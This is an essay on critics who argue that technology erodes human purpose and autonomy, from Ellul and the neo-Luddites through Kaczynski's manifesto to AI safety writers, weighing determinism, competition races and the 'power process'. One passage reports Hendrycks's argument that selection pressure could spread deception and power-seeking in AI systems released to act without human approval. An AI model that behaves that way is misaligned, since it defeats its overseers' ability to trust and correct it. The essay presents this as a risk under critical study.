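# Arguments that technology erodes human purpose and autonomy, from the critics of the 1990s to AI safety

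## The critics, the safety researchers and what they mean by purpose and autonomy

Since the middle of the twentieth century, a succession of writers has argued that modern technology takes away people's purpose and their control over their own lives. They argue that when a machine works well and does a job faster and better than a person, it can leave that person with little to do, or with no say in how society runs, however comfortable life becomes. The argument was most prominent in the 1990s, as personal computers, the internet and genetic engineering spread, and it has returned with artificial intelligence. Researchers who study the dangers of AI have adopted parts of it, sometimes from writers they agree with about little else.

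### The critics before 1995

Jacques Ellul (1912–1994) was a French sociologist, historian of law and lay theologian. His main book on *technique* appeared in French in 1954 and in English, as *The Technological Society*, in 1964. By *technique* he meant all methods that people choose for their efficiency, in every field of life, including assembly lines, advertising campaigns and training plans for athletes. He held that technique had come to grow by its own logic. Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, honoured him for helping to save French Jews. Mosaic's *The Unabomber, Technology, Nihilism, and a World without Moral Order* (2023) quotes the writer Stephen Hayward's judgement that Ellul never became an anti-technology radical.

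Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, traced the fear that technology is out of control through the history of political thought in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). Albert Borgmann, a German-born philosopher at the University of Montana, asked in *Technology and the Character of Contemporary Life* (1984) what people lose when devices supply warmth, food and music without requiring effort or skill.

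The argument gained the name of a movement, neo-Luddism, when Chellis Glendinning, a psychologist in New Mexico, published *Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto* (1990) in the magazine *Utne Reader*. The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines between 1811 and 1817, and Glendinning presented them as defenders of an older, more decentralised way of life against laissez-faire capitalism. According to Sale's *The Neo-Luddites*, she wanted to give legitimacy to people troubled by modern technology and to prepare for a common statement of their aims. Neo-Luddism never had a leader or a membership list, but it was visible enough for the Los Angeles Times to report, in *Stop the World* (1992), on a growing group of sceptics with the writer Jerry Mander as their "dean".

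Few of these people wanted to live without machines. The historian Theodore Roszak, in *In Defense of the Living Earth*, admitted enjoying films, electricity and even good television, and admired the word processor he was typing on. He thought a neo-Luddite could make such compromises. Neil Postman, a media scholar at New York University, did not accept the neo-Luddite label. His *Technopoly* (1992) is named after his term for a culture that draws its authority and aims from technology.

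Kirkpatrick Sale, a journalist and historian, embraced the label. In January 1995 he took a sledgehammer to a computer on stage at an *Utne Reader* forum. The English weavers had faced 14,000 soldiers, but according to *Utne Reader*'s *The Luddites are Back*, "not a single cop showed up" at Sale's performance. He published his history of the Luddites, *Rebels Against the Future*, the same year.

### Kaczynski's crimes and his manifesto

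Theodore Kaczynski, a former assistant professor of mathematics at Berkeley who had moved to a cabin in Montana, posted or planted 16 bombs between 1978 and 1995. He murdered three people with them: Hugh Scrutton, who owned a computer shop; Thomas Mosser, an advertising executive; and Gilbert Murray, the president of a forestry association. Most sources count 23 injured, while the FBI's *The Unabomber* (2008) gives 24. David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale, lost the use of his right hand and suffered damage to his right eye (Smithsonian Magazine, *When the Unabomber Was Arrested*). Investigators named the case UNABOM because the early targets were universities and airlines, and the press called the unknown man the Unabomber.

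In June 1995 Ted Kaczynski sent *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* a 35,000-word text, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, under the initials FC. He wrote that he would send a bomb to an unspecified destination "with intent to kill" unless one of them printed it within about three months. The Attorney General and the director of the FBI both recommended publication. On 19 September the *Post* distributed the text as an eight-page supplement with all 850,000 copies of the paper, and the two papers shared the cost. The *Los Angeles Times* reported the reactions in *Papers Publish Unabomber's Manuscript*. Reid Meloy, a forensic psychologist, called the decision "a gross mistake". Arthur Sulzberger, the publisher of the *Times*, reasoned that if the killings continued anyway, the papers would have lost only the cost of the newsprint.

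The decision helped investigators catch Kaczynski. His brother David came forward with letters whose language matched the manifesto, and agents arrested Kaczynski on 3 April 1996. He pleaded guilty in January 1998 and died in a federal prison in June 2023.

Prosecutors argued that Kaczynski's ideas were a cover for hatred, citing a 1971 journal entry in which he gave his motive as "simply personal revenge". In *Searching for Ecoterrorism*, Fleming (2024) re-examined the papers the FBI had taken from Kaczynski's cabin. Later in the same entry, Kaczynski named the "scientific and bureaucratic establishment" as the target of his revenge, and Fleming concludes that his motives were both personal and political. Fleming also finds that Kaczynski objected to technology much more than to environmental damage, which helps explain why so much of the manifesto is about human psychology.

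Kaczynski's crimes shaped the reputation of everyone who had made similar arguments. The self-styled Second Luddite Congress opened at Barnesville, Ohio, ten days after his arrest, and Glenn (1996) recalled in *Beardless in Barnesville* that his face was on newspapers everywhere. The word "Luddite" had suggested violence before the arrest, and according to a 1998 essay in Books & Culture, Glendinning's revival of the word had not removed that suggestion.

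This was an unfair description of the movement. Sale dismissed the manifesto in *The Nation* as "a woodenly written term paper", and radical environmentalists, the activists whose vocabulary was closest to Kaczynski's, overwhelmingly refused to attack people. Fleming cites a study whose author linked 11,562 illegal incidents from 1973 to 2010 to environmental and animal rights causes. Only four were fatal, and Kaczynski committed three of those. Even the anarchist John Zerzan, one of his staunchest defenders, objected that a bomb sent by post could easily kill a child or a mail carrier.

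Kaczynski killed in order to have readers, and anyone who discusses his manifesto has to face that. Moen (2019), in *The Unabomber's Ethics*, concedes the danger of making violence an effective way to spread ideas, but answers that these ideas are already widely known and that the worst outcome would be for them to stay so without careful criticism. The concern is still relevant. Translators have put the manifesto into more than a dozen languages, and a Mexican group that Kaczynski inspired began sending bombs to scientists in 2011, as UnHerd reports. The gunman who attacked a supermarket in Buffalo in 2022 quoted him. ICCT's *Ted Kaczynski, Anti-Technology Radicalism and Eco-Fascism* (2022) describes that attack and, for ethical reasons, provides no links to the primary texts.

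Leaving out the manifesto would still make the history inaccurate, because a passage from it introduced the argument to the computer scientists who later worried about AI. The manifesto also states a premise that other critics mostly left implicit. Kaczynski asserted that people need to set goals, work toward them, reach some of them and do all this on their own initiative. He called this the *power process*.

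Much else in the manifesto came from peaceful writers. Fleming traces its main ideas to Ellul, the zoologist Desmond Morris and the psychologist Martin Seligman. According to The Society Pages, David Kaczynski has said that his brother regarded Ellul's *The Technological Society* as his "bible". Ellul deserves the credit for the points he made first. Examining the manifesto's premises does not mean endorsing them or the murders, which were wrong whether or not the premises are sound. Moen finds some of the manifesto's worries reasonable but rejects its theory as a whole.

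### From Joy's essay to AI safety

Bill Joy read part of Kaczynski's manifesto without knowing who had written it. Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, and had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. In the autumn of 1998 he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar, and Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The book quoted a long passage from the manifesto about a future in which intelligent machines do everything better than people, but named Kaczynski as its author only on the next page.

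Joy was a friend of Gelernter's and felt that he could easily have been the next target. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an essay for the magazine *Wired*, he called Kaczynski's actions murderous and "criminally insane". He added that calling Kaczynski a Luddite did not dismiss the argument, and that he "saw some merit in the reasoning in this single passage". Joy insisted that he was not a Luddite himself. He mainly feared robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines that could copy themselves.

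*AI safety*, which studies how advanced AI could cause grave harm and how to prevent it, took shape as a field in the years after Joy's essay. Much of its work concerns *alignment*, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what the people it serves intend or value. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this for a very capable system.

Several of the field's founders came out of *transhumanism*, the view that people should be free to use technology to exceed present human limits, such as those on lifespan and intelligence. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, sixteen years before his book *Superintelligence* brought the risks of AI to a wide public. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, helped found the Singularity Institute in 2000 to hasten superhuman AI, and only later decided that the urgent problem was keeping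 such an AI from doing harm. Others had more conventional backgrounds, among them Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI.

The transhumanists began as the critics' opponents, because they looked forward to something like the redesign of human beings that Kaczynski dreaded. Moen was struck by how much the two sides nevertheless came to share. Both think that nobody can foresee where a new technology will lead, and that competition pushes companies and states to adopt it before anyone has learned to regulate it.

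Bostrom and Kaczynski disagree about which futures are possible. Bostrom and the bioethicist Julian Savulescu, another defender of human enhancement, believe that technology could also bring longer, richer and safer lives. Kaczynski thought that unless people returned to pre-industrial life, they would either go extinct or live in contented captivity, as in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. Moen observes that Kaczynski gave no argument for ruling out other outcomes, and that his confidence is hard to reconcile with his own view that no society can predict its long-term future.

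The second difference matters more for purpose and autonomy. AI safety began with the worry that a machine would do something its makers never wanted, while the critics worried that people would lose something even when machines did exactly what they wanted. Solving alignment would remove the first worry but not the second.

### Four things that "losing control" can mean

Writers on both sides speak of lost autonomy, agency or control, and they often mean different things. Four ideas need separating.

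*Purpose* means having goals that a person cares about and whose outcome depends on what that person does. *Individual self-direction* is a person's ability to choose and pursue their own goals, which is usually what "autonomy" means when applied to people. *Collective self-direction* is people's shared ability to steer their economy, culture and government. *Autonomous technology* is the causal claim that technical development follows its own logic and that no one can choose its course.

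Suppose that everyone in a city comes to rely on one navigation app.

A taxi driver has spent years learning the streets and takes pride in finding the quickest route. With a navigation app, any newcomer can find it just as well. She still decides where to work and how to live, and the city council still sets the rules for the app. But finding the quickest route no longer depends on her, so she has lost purpose in that part of her life without losing autonomy.

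A bicycle courier delivers medicines to patients. An app picks his deliveries, route and breaks, and he has forgotten how to find his way without it, so he has less individual self-direction. He still has a purpose, because he cares whether the medicine arrives and it arrives only if he pedals. Collective self-direction also remains, since the council could change the rules tomorrow.

Residents could lose collective self-direction even if the app left each of them free to go anywhere, for reasons of their own, and their work and families absorbed them as much as ever. Suppose the routing software determines which neighbourhoods get the traffic, the city has taken down its road signs, and ambulances cannot find an address without the app. If residents then vote to keep cars out of a district, the council has no practical way to carry out the vote.

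None of these stories shows whether the technology was autonomous. If the app's owners planned the dependence to sell advertising, somebody was directing the technology, and the thesis is false for this city, however much its people have lost. The thesis is close to the truth if every driver, firm and town adopted the app because the others had and none could realistically refuse, even if everyone is delighted with the result.

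Kaczynski's use of "autonomy" does not fit neatly into either the individual or the collective kind. In the manifesto, people must direct their own efforts. Half a dozen people who discuss a goal and reach it together meet this requirement, but members of a group so large that each person's part is insignificant do not. By that standard, a referendum of millions on the navigation app would give nobody any autonomy, although it would be a clear case of collective self-direction. Safety researchers who want humanity to stay in control of AI generally mean collective control, so Kaczynski could have granted that they had succeeded completely and still concluded that individuals lacked autonomy.

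The critics' case comes down to five claims:

- Nobody steers technology. Ellul is the main source, and Winner the most careful examiner.
- Ease removes purpose. Borgmann and Kaczynski argued this in very different tones.
- Tools take over judgement, as people defer to experts, procedures and machines. This was Postman's theme.
- Societies drift into dependence on machines that they can no longer switch off, which is half of the passage that alarmed Joy.
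- Institutions cease to need people, and so lose their reason to look after them or listen to them. The other half of that passage concerns an elite for whom the masses have become superfluous.

A reader can accept some of these five claims and reject the rest. Someone might think that effort matters a great deal to a good life and that governments steer technology well when they try. But the claim that nobody steers technology bears on the other four, because a society able to choose its technology could decide to avoid the harms they describe.

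## Technology as a system that nobody steers

Those who claim that nobody steers technology accept that people invent every machine, pay for it and decide to switch it on. They argue that each person chooses among the few options that earlier technology has left open, and that these choices together set a course that no person or government picked and that none can change.

### Ellul's technique

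In Ellul's sense of the word, a police station's card index is as much a technique as a lathe is. People choose such methods for their efficiency, and Ellul argued in *The Technological Society* that this standard leaves them nothing to decide. Each task has "one best way", and once somebody has measured it, people can no more choose the answer than they can choose whether 4 is larger than 3. He wrote that a person who compares two methods and takes the more efficient one is only recording a result, which a machine could do.

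Ellul stated two laws of technical growth. Within a given civilisation, technical progress is irreversible, and it tends to follow a geometric progression, in which each step multiplies the total by the same factor. He based the second law on the way techniques combine. Modern propaganda, for example, came out of mass communication, psychology, commerce and authoritarian government. Counting the possible combinations partly supports this law. Ten techniques can pair up in 45 ways and twenty in 190, so doubling the number of techniques more than quadruples the pairs, but that is still slower than a geometric progression. Each new technique doubles the number of combinations only if combinations of every size count, and most of those will be useless.

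People also add techniques to repair the damage that earlier ones did. For example, households installed waste-disposal units in their sinks, the ground-up food polluted the rivers, and engineers had to find ways to put oxygen back into the water. Individual inventors hardly matter in this process. Ellul noted that by 1939 researchers in Germany, Norway, the Soviet Union, the United States and France had all reached nearly the same point in splitting the atom. This is good evidence that the bomb did not depend on any single physicist, but weaker evidence that it did not depend on governments, and Ellul conceded that state action was the deciding factor in atomic research.

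He nevertheless concluded that "everything which is technique is necessarily used as soon as it is available", whether for good or evil. He called this the principal law of the age, and he held that atomic research had to produce the bomb before it could produce power stations. Later events count against both claims. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and Canada, West Germany and Japan built nuclear power stations without building bombs, though they drew on knowledge from bomb programmes.

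It is hard to tell how literally Ellul meant all this. Near the end of the book, he wrote of the technical world that it is "vanity to pretend it can be checked or guided". Yet in a foreword for American readers he denied being a fatalist, spoke of probabilities, and named three things that could prove his forecast wrong: a general war, an intervention by God, or enough people seeing the threat and resolving to assert their freedom. By including the last, he admitted that people could steer technology, though he did not expect them to.

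### Winner's reverse adaptation

Ellul's comparison with 3 and 4 does not fully hold because methods, unlike numbers, usually cannot be ranked on a single scale. One way of teaching children to write may be cheaper while another produces better writers, and nobody can measure which method is preferable until someone has decided what the teaching is for.

Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, described how people can lose control of that decision. He called the process *reverse adaptation*, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means", and thought it often happened in large technical systems. It reverses the usual picture, in which a person starts with an end, chooses a tool to serve it and judges the result against that end. One of his examples was the American college entrance test. A machine could score only pencil marks in boxes, so the test contained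 only questions that pupils could answer that way. Pupils spent much of their last school years practising for it, and by the 1970s teachers were telling the testing organisation that schools would stop valuing writing if the test left it out, even though nobody had decided that writing mattered less.

The testing organisation eventually responded by adding a compulsory essay to its main test in 2005, but it made the essay optional in 2016 and dropped it in 2021. In this case at least, people managed to restore a purpose to the system but then had trouble keeping it there.

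AI scribes, programs that listen to a medical consultation and write up the notes, may become another example. Their promoters promise doctors more time for patients, but Brosnahan (2025), in *Totalitarian Technics*, points out that a clinic could use the saved time to fit in more appointments and collect more data. His argument is conceptual and includes no figures from clinics, so it remains a hypothesis to test.

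Winner argued that the people in charge of technology have less control over it than is commonly assumed, though he did not think it ran itself. He also accepted that markets influence which inventions appear. But an electricity or telephone network works only if its managers can count on everything it depends on, including fuel, parts and customers. So they extend their planning to cover these things, and any purpose that would disrupt the plan tends to disappear. This is why he changed the question from "Who governs?" to "What governs?" in his book, as The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy* points out.

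### Kaczynski's five principles

Kaczynski tried to reach a similar conclusion from general observations about history. Writing as FC, he set out five principles in paragraphs 99 to 110 of the manifesto:

1. A small change to a long-term historical trend almost always wears off.
2. A change large enough to alter such a trend permanently will alter the whole society.
3. Nobody can predict the consequences of a change that large.
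4. Nobody can design a new kind of society on paper and expect it to work as planned.
5. People do not consciously and rationally choose the form of their society.

He presented these as rules of thumb with exceptions, and claimed that the fifth follows from the other four. By this reasoning, nobody gets the society they choose, because a modest reform, such as a campaign against political corruption, fades once the reformers relax, and a drastic one has effects they never wanted.

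The weak point is the first principle, which Kaczynski himself called almost a tautology, since a trend that small changes could divert would not be a long-term trend. The principle is true but nearly useless, because nobody can tell beforehand which trends will prove to be long-term. The American Revolution looks like a counterexample, a deliberate and lasting choice of a form of society. Kaczynski answered that British society was already moving toward representative democracy, so the founders had only pushed a trend along. By that reasoning, every reform that lasts went with the trend and every reform that fails went against it, so no episode could count as evidence against the principle.

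His third and fourth principles are more solid, since large changes do have effects that nobody foresees. But people who cannot plan a whole society may still choose sensibly about parts of it. Without a plan for society as a whole, governments removed lead from petrol country by country over about half a century, ending with Algeria in 2021.

Kaczynski expected this piecemeal method to fail because he thought the parts of modern technology depended on one another. Medical progress, he argued in paragraphs 121 to 124, depends on chemistry, physics, biology and computing, and advanced treatment needs equipment that only a rich and technically advanced economy can supply. A society therefore could not keep modern medicine and give up the rest. He thought medical progress would also do harm by itself. If doctors cured diabetes, people with a genetic tendency to it would survive and have children,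 the genes would spread, and governments would end up regulating human heredity. A code of ethics would not protect people, because whoever wrote it would be imposing their own values on everyone else's genes.

He was right that medicine needs a chemical industry, but it doesn't need everything that industry makes. Asthma inhalers used to contain chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer. When governments phased those out, manufacturers switched to other propellants and patients kept their inhalers. The genetic argument is even weaker. Most diabetes is type 2, which usually appears after people have had their children, so natural selection never did much to remove the genes, and better treatment would take many generations to change how common they are.

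### The car and the two neighbours

The manifesto's account of the car is better because it describes a mechanism anyone can check. When cars arrived, FC wrote in paragraph 127, they took nothing from people who walked. Buying one was optional, and drivers could travel faster and farther. Then cars became so numerous that governments had to regulate them, requiring licences and insurance and installing traffic lights that also hold up pedestrians. Meanwhile homes, shops and workplaces moved apart, until most people could no longer walk between them. By then people who had never wanted a car needed one, or had to rely on buses and trains, which gave them even less control over where and when they travelled. The buyers had each chosen freely, but their combined purchases had changed the options open to everyone else.

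How much people have to rely on cars still depends on decisions about streets. In the 1950s and 1960s, Dutch planners were clearing city space for cars, much as American planners were. Dutch governments changed course after protests over children killed in traffic and the oil crisis of 1973, and people in the Netherlands now make over a quarter of their trips by bicycle. The car stayed, as Kaczynski would have predicted, and the Dutch still own about one for every two inhabitants, but the change in policy left them less obliged to drive.

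He illustrated the general pattern in paragraph 125 with two neighbours who own equal amounts of land, one of them stronger than the other. The stronger man demands a piece of the weaker man's land, the weaker man refuses, and they settle on half the demand. Later the stronger man comes back. Suppose he demands half of the weaker man's remaining land each time and gets half of what he demands. The weaker man then loses a quarter of his remaining land in every round, and after *n* rounds he keeps (3/4)^*n* of what he started with. That is 75% after one round, about 42% after three and about 6% after ten, although each compromise looked moderate when he made it.

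The result depends on the assumption that the weaker man never reverses a compromise. If he instead wins back a tenth of all the land he has lost so far after each round, he has about 32% left after ten rounds, and his share eventually settles near 31%. Small recoveries are enough to keep him from losing everything, provided they continue. The story also assumes a fixed amount of land, so whatever technology gains, freedom loses. That assumption fits surveillance cameras better than the contraceptive pill, which expanded its users' freedom.

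Kaczynski saw that he needed the assumption and defended it. FC asserted that, short of the overthrow of the whole system, "technology can never take a step back". All laws and customs break down eventually, but an invention remains available, so a ban has to fail only once to let the technology through. A ban with a 2% chance of failing in any given year has a 36% chance of lasting fifty years and a 13% chance of lasting a hundred. These figures assume that a broken ban is never restored.

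### Technologies that people stopped

By 1974, manufacturers all over the world were putting CFCs into refrigerators and spray cans. That year the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases would destroy ozone. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987, every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and production of the substances it controls has fallen by about 99%. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that someone was emitting one of the banned gases again, and researchers traced much of it to eastern China. People restored compliance with the ban, and emissions dropped sharply over the following year.

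FC predicted that no code restricting human genetic engineering could hold for long. Human reproductive cloning has not borne this out so far. Dozens of countries banned it after Scottish researchers announced Dolly the sheep in 1997, and nobody has credibly reported a cloned child, although Chinese researchers announced cloned monkeys in 2018. Embryo editing comes closer to fitting the prediction. The biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins in 2018, and a Chinese court then sent him to prison for three years.

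Supersonic airliners do not clearly support either side. Congress stopped paying for an American one in 1971, the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, and Concorde retired in 2003, after which airline passengers could no longer cross the Atlantic at supersonic speed. But Concorde burned so much fuel per passenger that it failed by Ellul's standard of efficiency. And in June 2025 President Trump ordered the aviation authorities to repeal the ban, the kind of reversal Kaczynski predicted.

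A determinist can answer the other cases too. Ellul applied his law of irreversibility only to techniques taken together, and granted that any single technique may run into barriers. Kaczynski allowed that people can give up an invention when a more advanced one replaces it, as happened with CFCs, and that the system may solve its environmental problems when this serves the system. Some of the replacements for CFCs also created a new problem, as in Ellul's story about the rivers. They turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase them down as well.

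These answers defend the thesis by narrowing it to a claim about technology as a whole. That claim is probably true, since no industrial society has deliberately cut back its technical capacity across the board. But it gives no reason to think that people cannot stop a particular technology that worries them. The halted technologies offer limited reassurance, however, because CFCs had substitutes and few manufacturers, hardly anyone wanted a cloned child, and few people could afford Concorde. None of the three would have given a country that kept it a decisive advantage over one that gave it up.

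### Feenberg and the bicycle

Sociologists of technology dispute the thesis by looking at an earlier stage, before an invention's form is settled. Pinch and Bijker, in *The social construction of facts and artefacts*, argued that different groups interpret the same object differently, and that its final form depends on how they resolve those differences. Their main example was the bicycle. The standard machine of the 1870s had an enormous front wheel, which athletic young men enjoyed and many other people found too dangerous. When John Dunlop offered the air-filled tyre as a cure for vibration, engineers found it troublesome, others found it ugly, and racing cyclists did not mind vibration. Resistance collapsed after riders with air tyres started winning races.

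Riders had to care about speed before any measurement could settle which tyre was better. The faster tyre did win as soon as people had measured it, which could be read as support for Ellul, but it was the best way only if the goal was to go fast.

In *Subversive Rationalization* (1992), the American philosopher Andrew Feenberg made a political argument against determinism. He divided it into two beliefs, that technology advances along a single track and that society has to adapt to whatever point it has reached, and rejected both. *Between Reason and Experience*, a review of one of his later books in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, names Ellul as the most famous determinist. One of Feenberg's examples was the British debate over child labour in the 1840s, when opponents of regulation warned that limits would defy economic necessity. Parliament imposed the limits, manufacturers reorganised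 the work, and people came to think of children as pupils instead of workers.

Feenberg thought that corporate and military leaders, and professions such as medicine and engineering, had far more influence than voters over how cities grow and what work is like. On his account, people do steer technology, but the public did not elect them. Anyone who cares about collective self-direction may find this as bad as Ellul's picture, though it is a more familiar kind of problem because voters have taken power away from unelected people before.

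Winner (1986), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, valued the sociologists' work on the social origins of machines but objected that, taken literally, it "suggests that technical things do not matter at all". Even if a historian shows whose interests shaped a motorway network, the residents still have to live with the motorways. David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, had argued in 1980 that while a technology is young and easy to change, nobody knows what harm it will do, and by the time they know, changing it is slow and expensive. The bicycle was still at the early stage in 1880, whereas the car had reached the later one by 1970. On this account, control of technology depends on cost and timing, which is a much weaker claim than Ellul's.

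### Competition in place of technique

Many writers on AI explain the lack of steering by competition, without reference to technique. The idea was already in the manifesto, where FC observed that small-business owners often have to adopt new technology to remain competitive. Kaczynski developed it into a theory in *Anti-Tech Revolution* (2016), which he wrote in prison. He called anything that tends to promote its own survival and growth a *self-propagating system*, and he counted companies and states among them. He argued that natural selection favours systems that pursue short-term advantage with little regard for the long term. In his example of rival kingdoms in a forest, a kingdom that clears more trees can grow more food and raise a larger army, so a kingdom that spares its trees for later generations loses its land to a neighbour that did not. Modern transport and communications let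 the winners operate worldwide, and Kaczynski concluded that their competition would leave the planet dead.

The mechanism is real, but his argument depends on it working unchecked. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared pastures, forests and water for centuries without ruining them. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 barred residents from sending more cows to the common alp than they could feed through the winter. Natural selection also works best on large populations with a quick turnover, so it is a poor model for a few dozen states that watch one another and can bargain.

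Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist and blogger, described the same mechanism in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), without Kaczynski's politics. The title refers to a biblical god to whom people sacrificed their children, which Allen Ginsberg used as a symbol of industrial civilisation in his poem *Howl*. One of Alexander's examples is a lake with 1,000 fish farms. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so if they all pollute, none of them earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month and stops one farm's pollution. If every owner runs a filter, each earns $700. An owner who then switches his filter off saves $300 and loses $1 to his own waste, so he earns $999. Every owner gains $299 by doing this, whatever the others do, but if they all do it they earn nothing, and no owner can prevent that alone.

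Alexander thought that traps of this kind explain many outcomes that nobody wants, including arms races. He feared that new technology would remove the limits that have kept these traps from destroying everything people value. He hoped that a superintelligent AI with human values might one day be strong enough to end them, a remedy that Kaczynski would have strongly opposed.

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, applied the idea of natural selection to AI systems themselves in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection needs variation, inheritance, and some variants that spread more than others, and Hendrycks argued that AI meets all three conditions. Developers make many different systems and base new ones on old ones, and companies and armies adopt the ones that perform best. A firm that insists on human approval for every step will lose business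 to a firm that lets its AI act alone. He warned that over many rounds, the traits that help a system get adopted and stay in use would spread, and that these could include deception and the pursuit of power, even if no designer wanted them.

Dog breeders have also long practised selection, and they got friendly animals because they decided which dogs would breed. The result depends heavily on who selects and what they can see. A buyer can tell whether an AI system saves money much more easily than whether it is honest. Hendrycks's worry is strongest for traits like honesty that are hard for buyers to judge, and it is close to Winner's point about the pencil marks.

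### Why AI developers say they cannot slow down alone

Heads of AI companies have described their situation in similar terms. In his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the progress of AI inexorable and wrote, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." The same month, OpenAI reserved the right, in a revised policy on dangerous capabilities, to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up a one-sided commitment, made in 2023, to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping while competitors went ahead would not help anyone.

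The first half of Amodei's remark about the bus could have come from Ellul. At Davos in January 2026, he gave a different explanation, describing a race and suggesting how it could end. Appearing with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, he said he would prefer a slower pace, but that geopolitical rivals were building the same technology and an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. If those rivals could not buy the chips, he said, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident that the two of them could work it out.

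Companies' claims that they cannot slow down deserve some suspicion, because a company that profits from speed has a motive for saying so, and each one that says it gives the others a reason to say it too. Competition may also be only part of the reason they keep going. In *AI and the Myth of the Machine*, McGlynn (2026) observes that optimists and pessimists about AI tend to envision the same promised land and disagree mainly about the chances of reaching it alive. He traces this to what the critic Lewis Mumford called the myth of the machine, the faith that better technology brings better lives. Unlike the fish farmers, who would all gladly keep their filters if the others did, a developer who believes in the promised land might want to go on even if everyone else stopped.

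Where competition is the cause, though, people can agree to restrain it, which they could not do with a law of history. On Alexander's lake, the owners could agree to hire an inspector who reliably fines every unfiltered farm $300 a month, more than the $299 an owner would gain by not filtering. Kaczynski could reply that inspectors need power and that the powerful have rivals of their own, so the same competition starts again one level up. He may be right about some races. Whether he is right about AI depends on how many companies and countries can build the most capable systems, how well they can monitor each other, and how much one of them would gain by cheating. Governments can influence all of these, for instance through the supply of chips, without first having to change the direction of technology as a whole.

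## The claim that people need effort to have a purpose

A society that controlled its technology well might still use it to make life as easy as possible. Kaczynski argued that this ease would itself be harmful, because people who get what they need without effort soon have little to live for.

### The power process

FC made the argument in paragraphs 33 to 76 of the manifesto. It has seven premises:

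1. People need the power process, which has four elements: a goal, effort, success at least some of the time and, for most people, autonomy in Kaczynski's sense of directing the effort alone or in a small group.
2. People who cannot go through the power process become bored, demoralised, frustrated or depressed.
3. Some human drives take hardly any effort to satisfy, some take serious effort, and some stay unsatisfied however hard a person tries. Only the drives that take serious effort provide the power process.
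4. Industrial society makes food, clothing and shelter easy to get, and puts security beyond the individual's control.
5. The goals that still take serious effort are increasingly artificial. Advertisers create some of them, and people invent others in order to have something to strive for.
6. For most people artificial goals do not fully meet the need, and most jobs leave little autonomy.
7. Society cannot solve the problem by handing out opportunities, because people who receive their opportunities from the system still depend on it.

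Kaczynski concluded that purposelessness and frustration are permanent features of industrial life, and that only a revolution against industry could end them.

FC imagined a man who can have anything just by wishing for it. He has a lot of fun at first, then grows bored, and may eventually become clinically depressed. FC saw the same decline in leisured aristocracies, though not in those that had to fight to keep their power. FC added in a note that the goals need not be grand, since for much of history it was enough to find the day's food for oneself and one's family.

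FC argued that a person in industrial society gets food and shelter by learning some minor skill, arriving at work on time and obeying. But people have little control over their own safety, which depends on things like how well strangers maintain a nuclear power station or how much pesticide gets into their food. FC contrasted them with a hunter threatened by a fierce animal, who may die but can fight back.

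Kaczynski therefore had two complaints about modern life, that it is too easy and that people do not control it. He combined them in another note, where he wrote that purposelessness seemed to have eased over the previous fifteen years or so, because people felt less secure and the search for security gave them a goal. He thought they were now frustrated instead. If secure people are purposeless and insecure people are frustrated, almost any kind of modern unhappiness fits the theory, and only evidence that people are doing well could count against it.

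FC considered other explanations for modern unhappiness, including rapid change and the break-up of communities, and used the nineteenth-century American frontier to argue against them. Many settlers lived miles from any neighbour, and a man born in a log cabin beyond the reach of the law might end up with a regular job in an orderly town. Yet FC thought the settlers were optimistic and self-confident, because they had made the changes themselves. The comparison was sensible to attempt, but FC gave no figures on how settlers felt, and the people whose land the settlers took had the same changes forced on them.

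FC also conceded that love, sex and status often still take serious effort, but asserted without argument that for most people this effort is not enough. That is a big concession, because finding a partner, keeping friends and getting on with relatives take up much of most people's lives, and industry has not made them noticeably easier.

The first premise also confuses effort with making a difference. If purpose means caring about an outcome that depends on what one does, a blood donor can have it with little effort, since a stranger may live because the donor lay on a couch for ten minutes. A man who fishes all night in a bay with no fish works hard, but his effort does not give him purpose in this sense because it cannot change the outcome. Kaczynski's argument requires effort to matter in its own right, and much of the evidence that seems to support it shows instead that people like to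 be useful.

### Surrogate activities

Many people with easy lives are not bored. Kaczynski explained this with the idea of a *surrogate activity*, a pursuit that someone takes up only for the fulfilment of having something to pursue. In paragraph 39, he tests for one by imagining that a person who devotes much time and energy to a goal instead had to spend most of the day meeting biological needs, through work that was varied and interesting for both body and mind. If the person would not then feel seriously deprived at missing the original goal, pursuing it was a surrogate activity.

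FC's example was Hirohito, the emperor of Japan and a distinguished marine biologist. FC argued that if Hirohito had needed to do interesting work to get his food, he would hardly have felt deprived for not knowing the anatomy and life cycles of sea creatures. FC therefore considered his research a surrogate activity.

FC applied the same reasoning to science as a whole. It argued that a chemist may care intensely about an obscure compound but not at all about how to classify a beetle, while the reverse is true of an entomologist. FC concluded that neither is really curious, since a chemist who had become an insurance broker would have cared about insurance. FC also did not believe that scientists work to benefit humanity. Its example was Edward Teller, a physicist who helped to develop the hydrogen bomb, who was passionate about nuclear power but not about other humanitarian causes.

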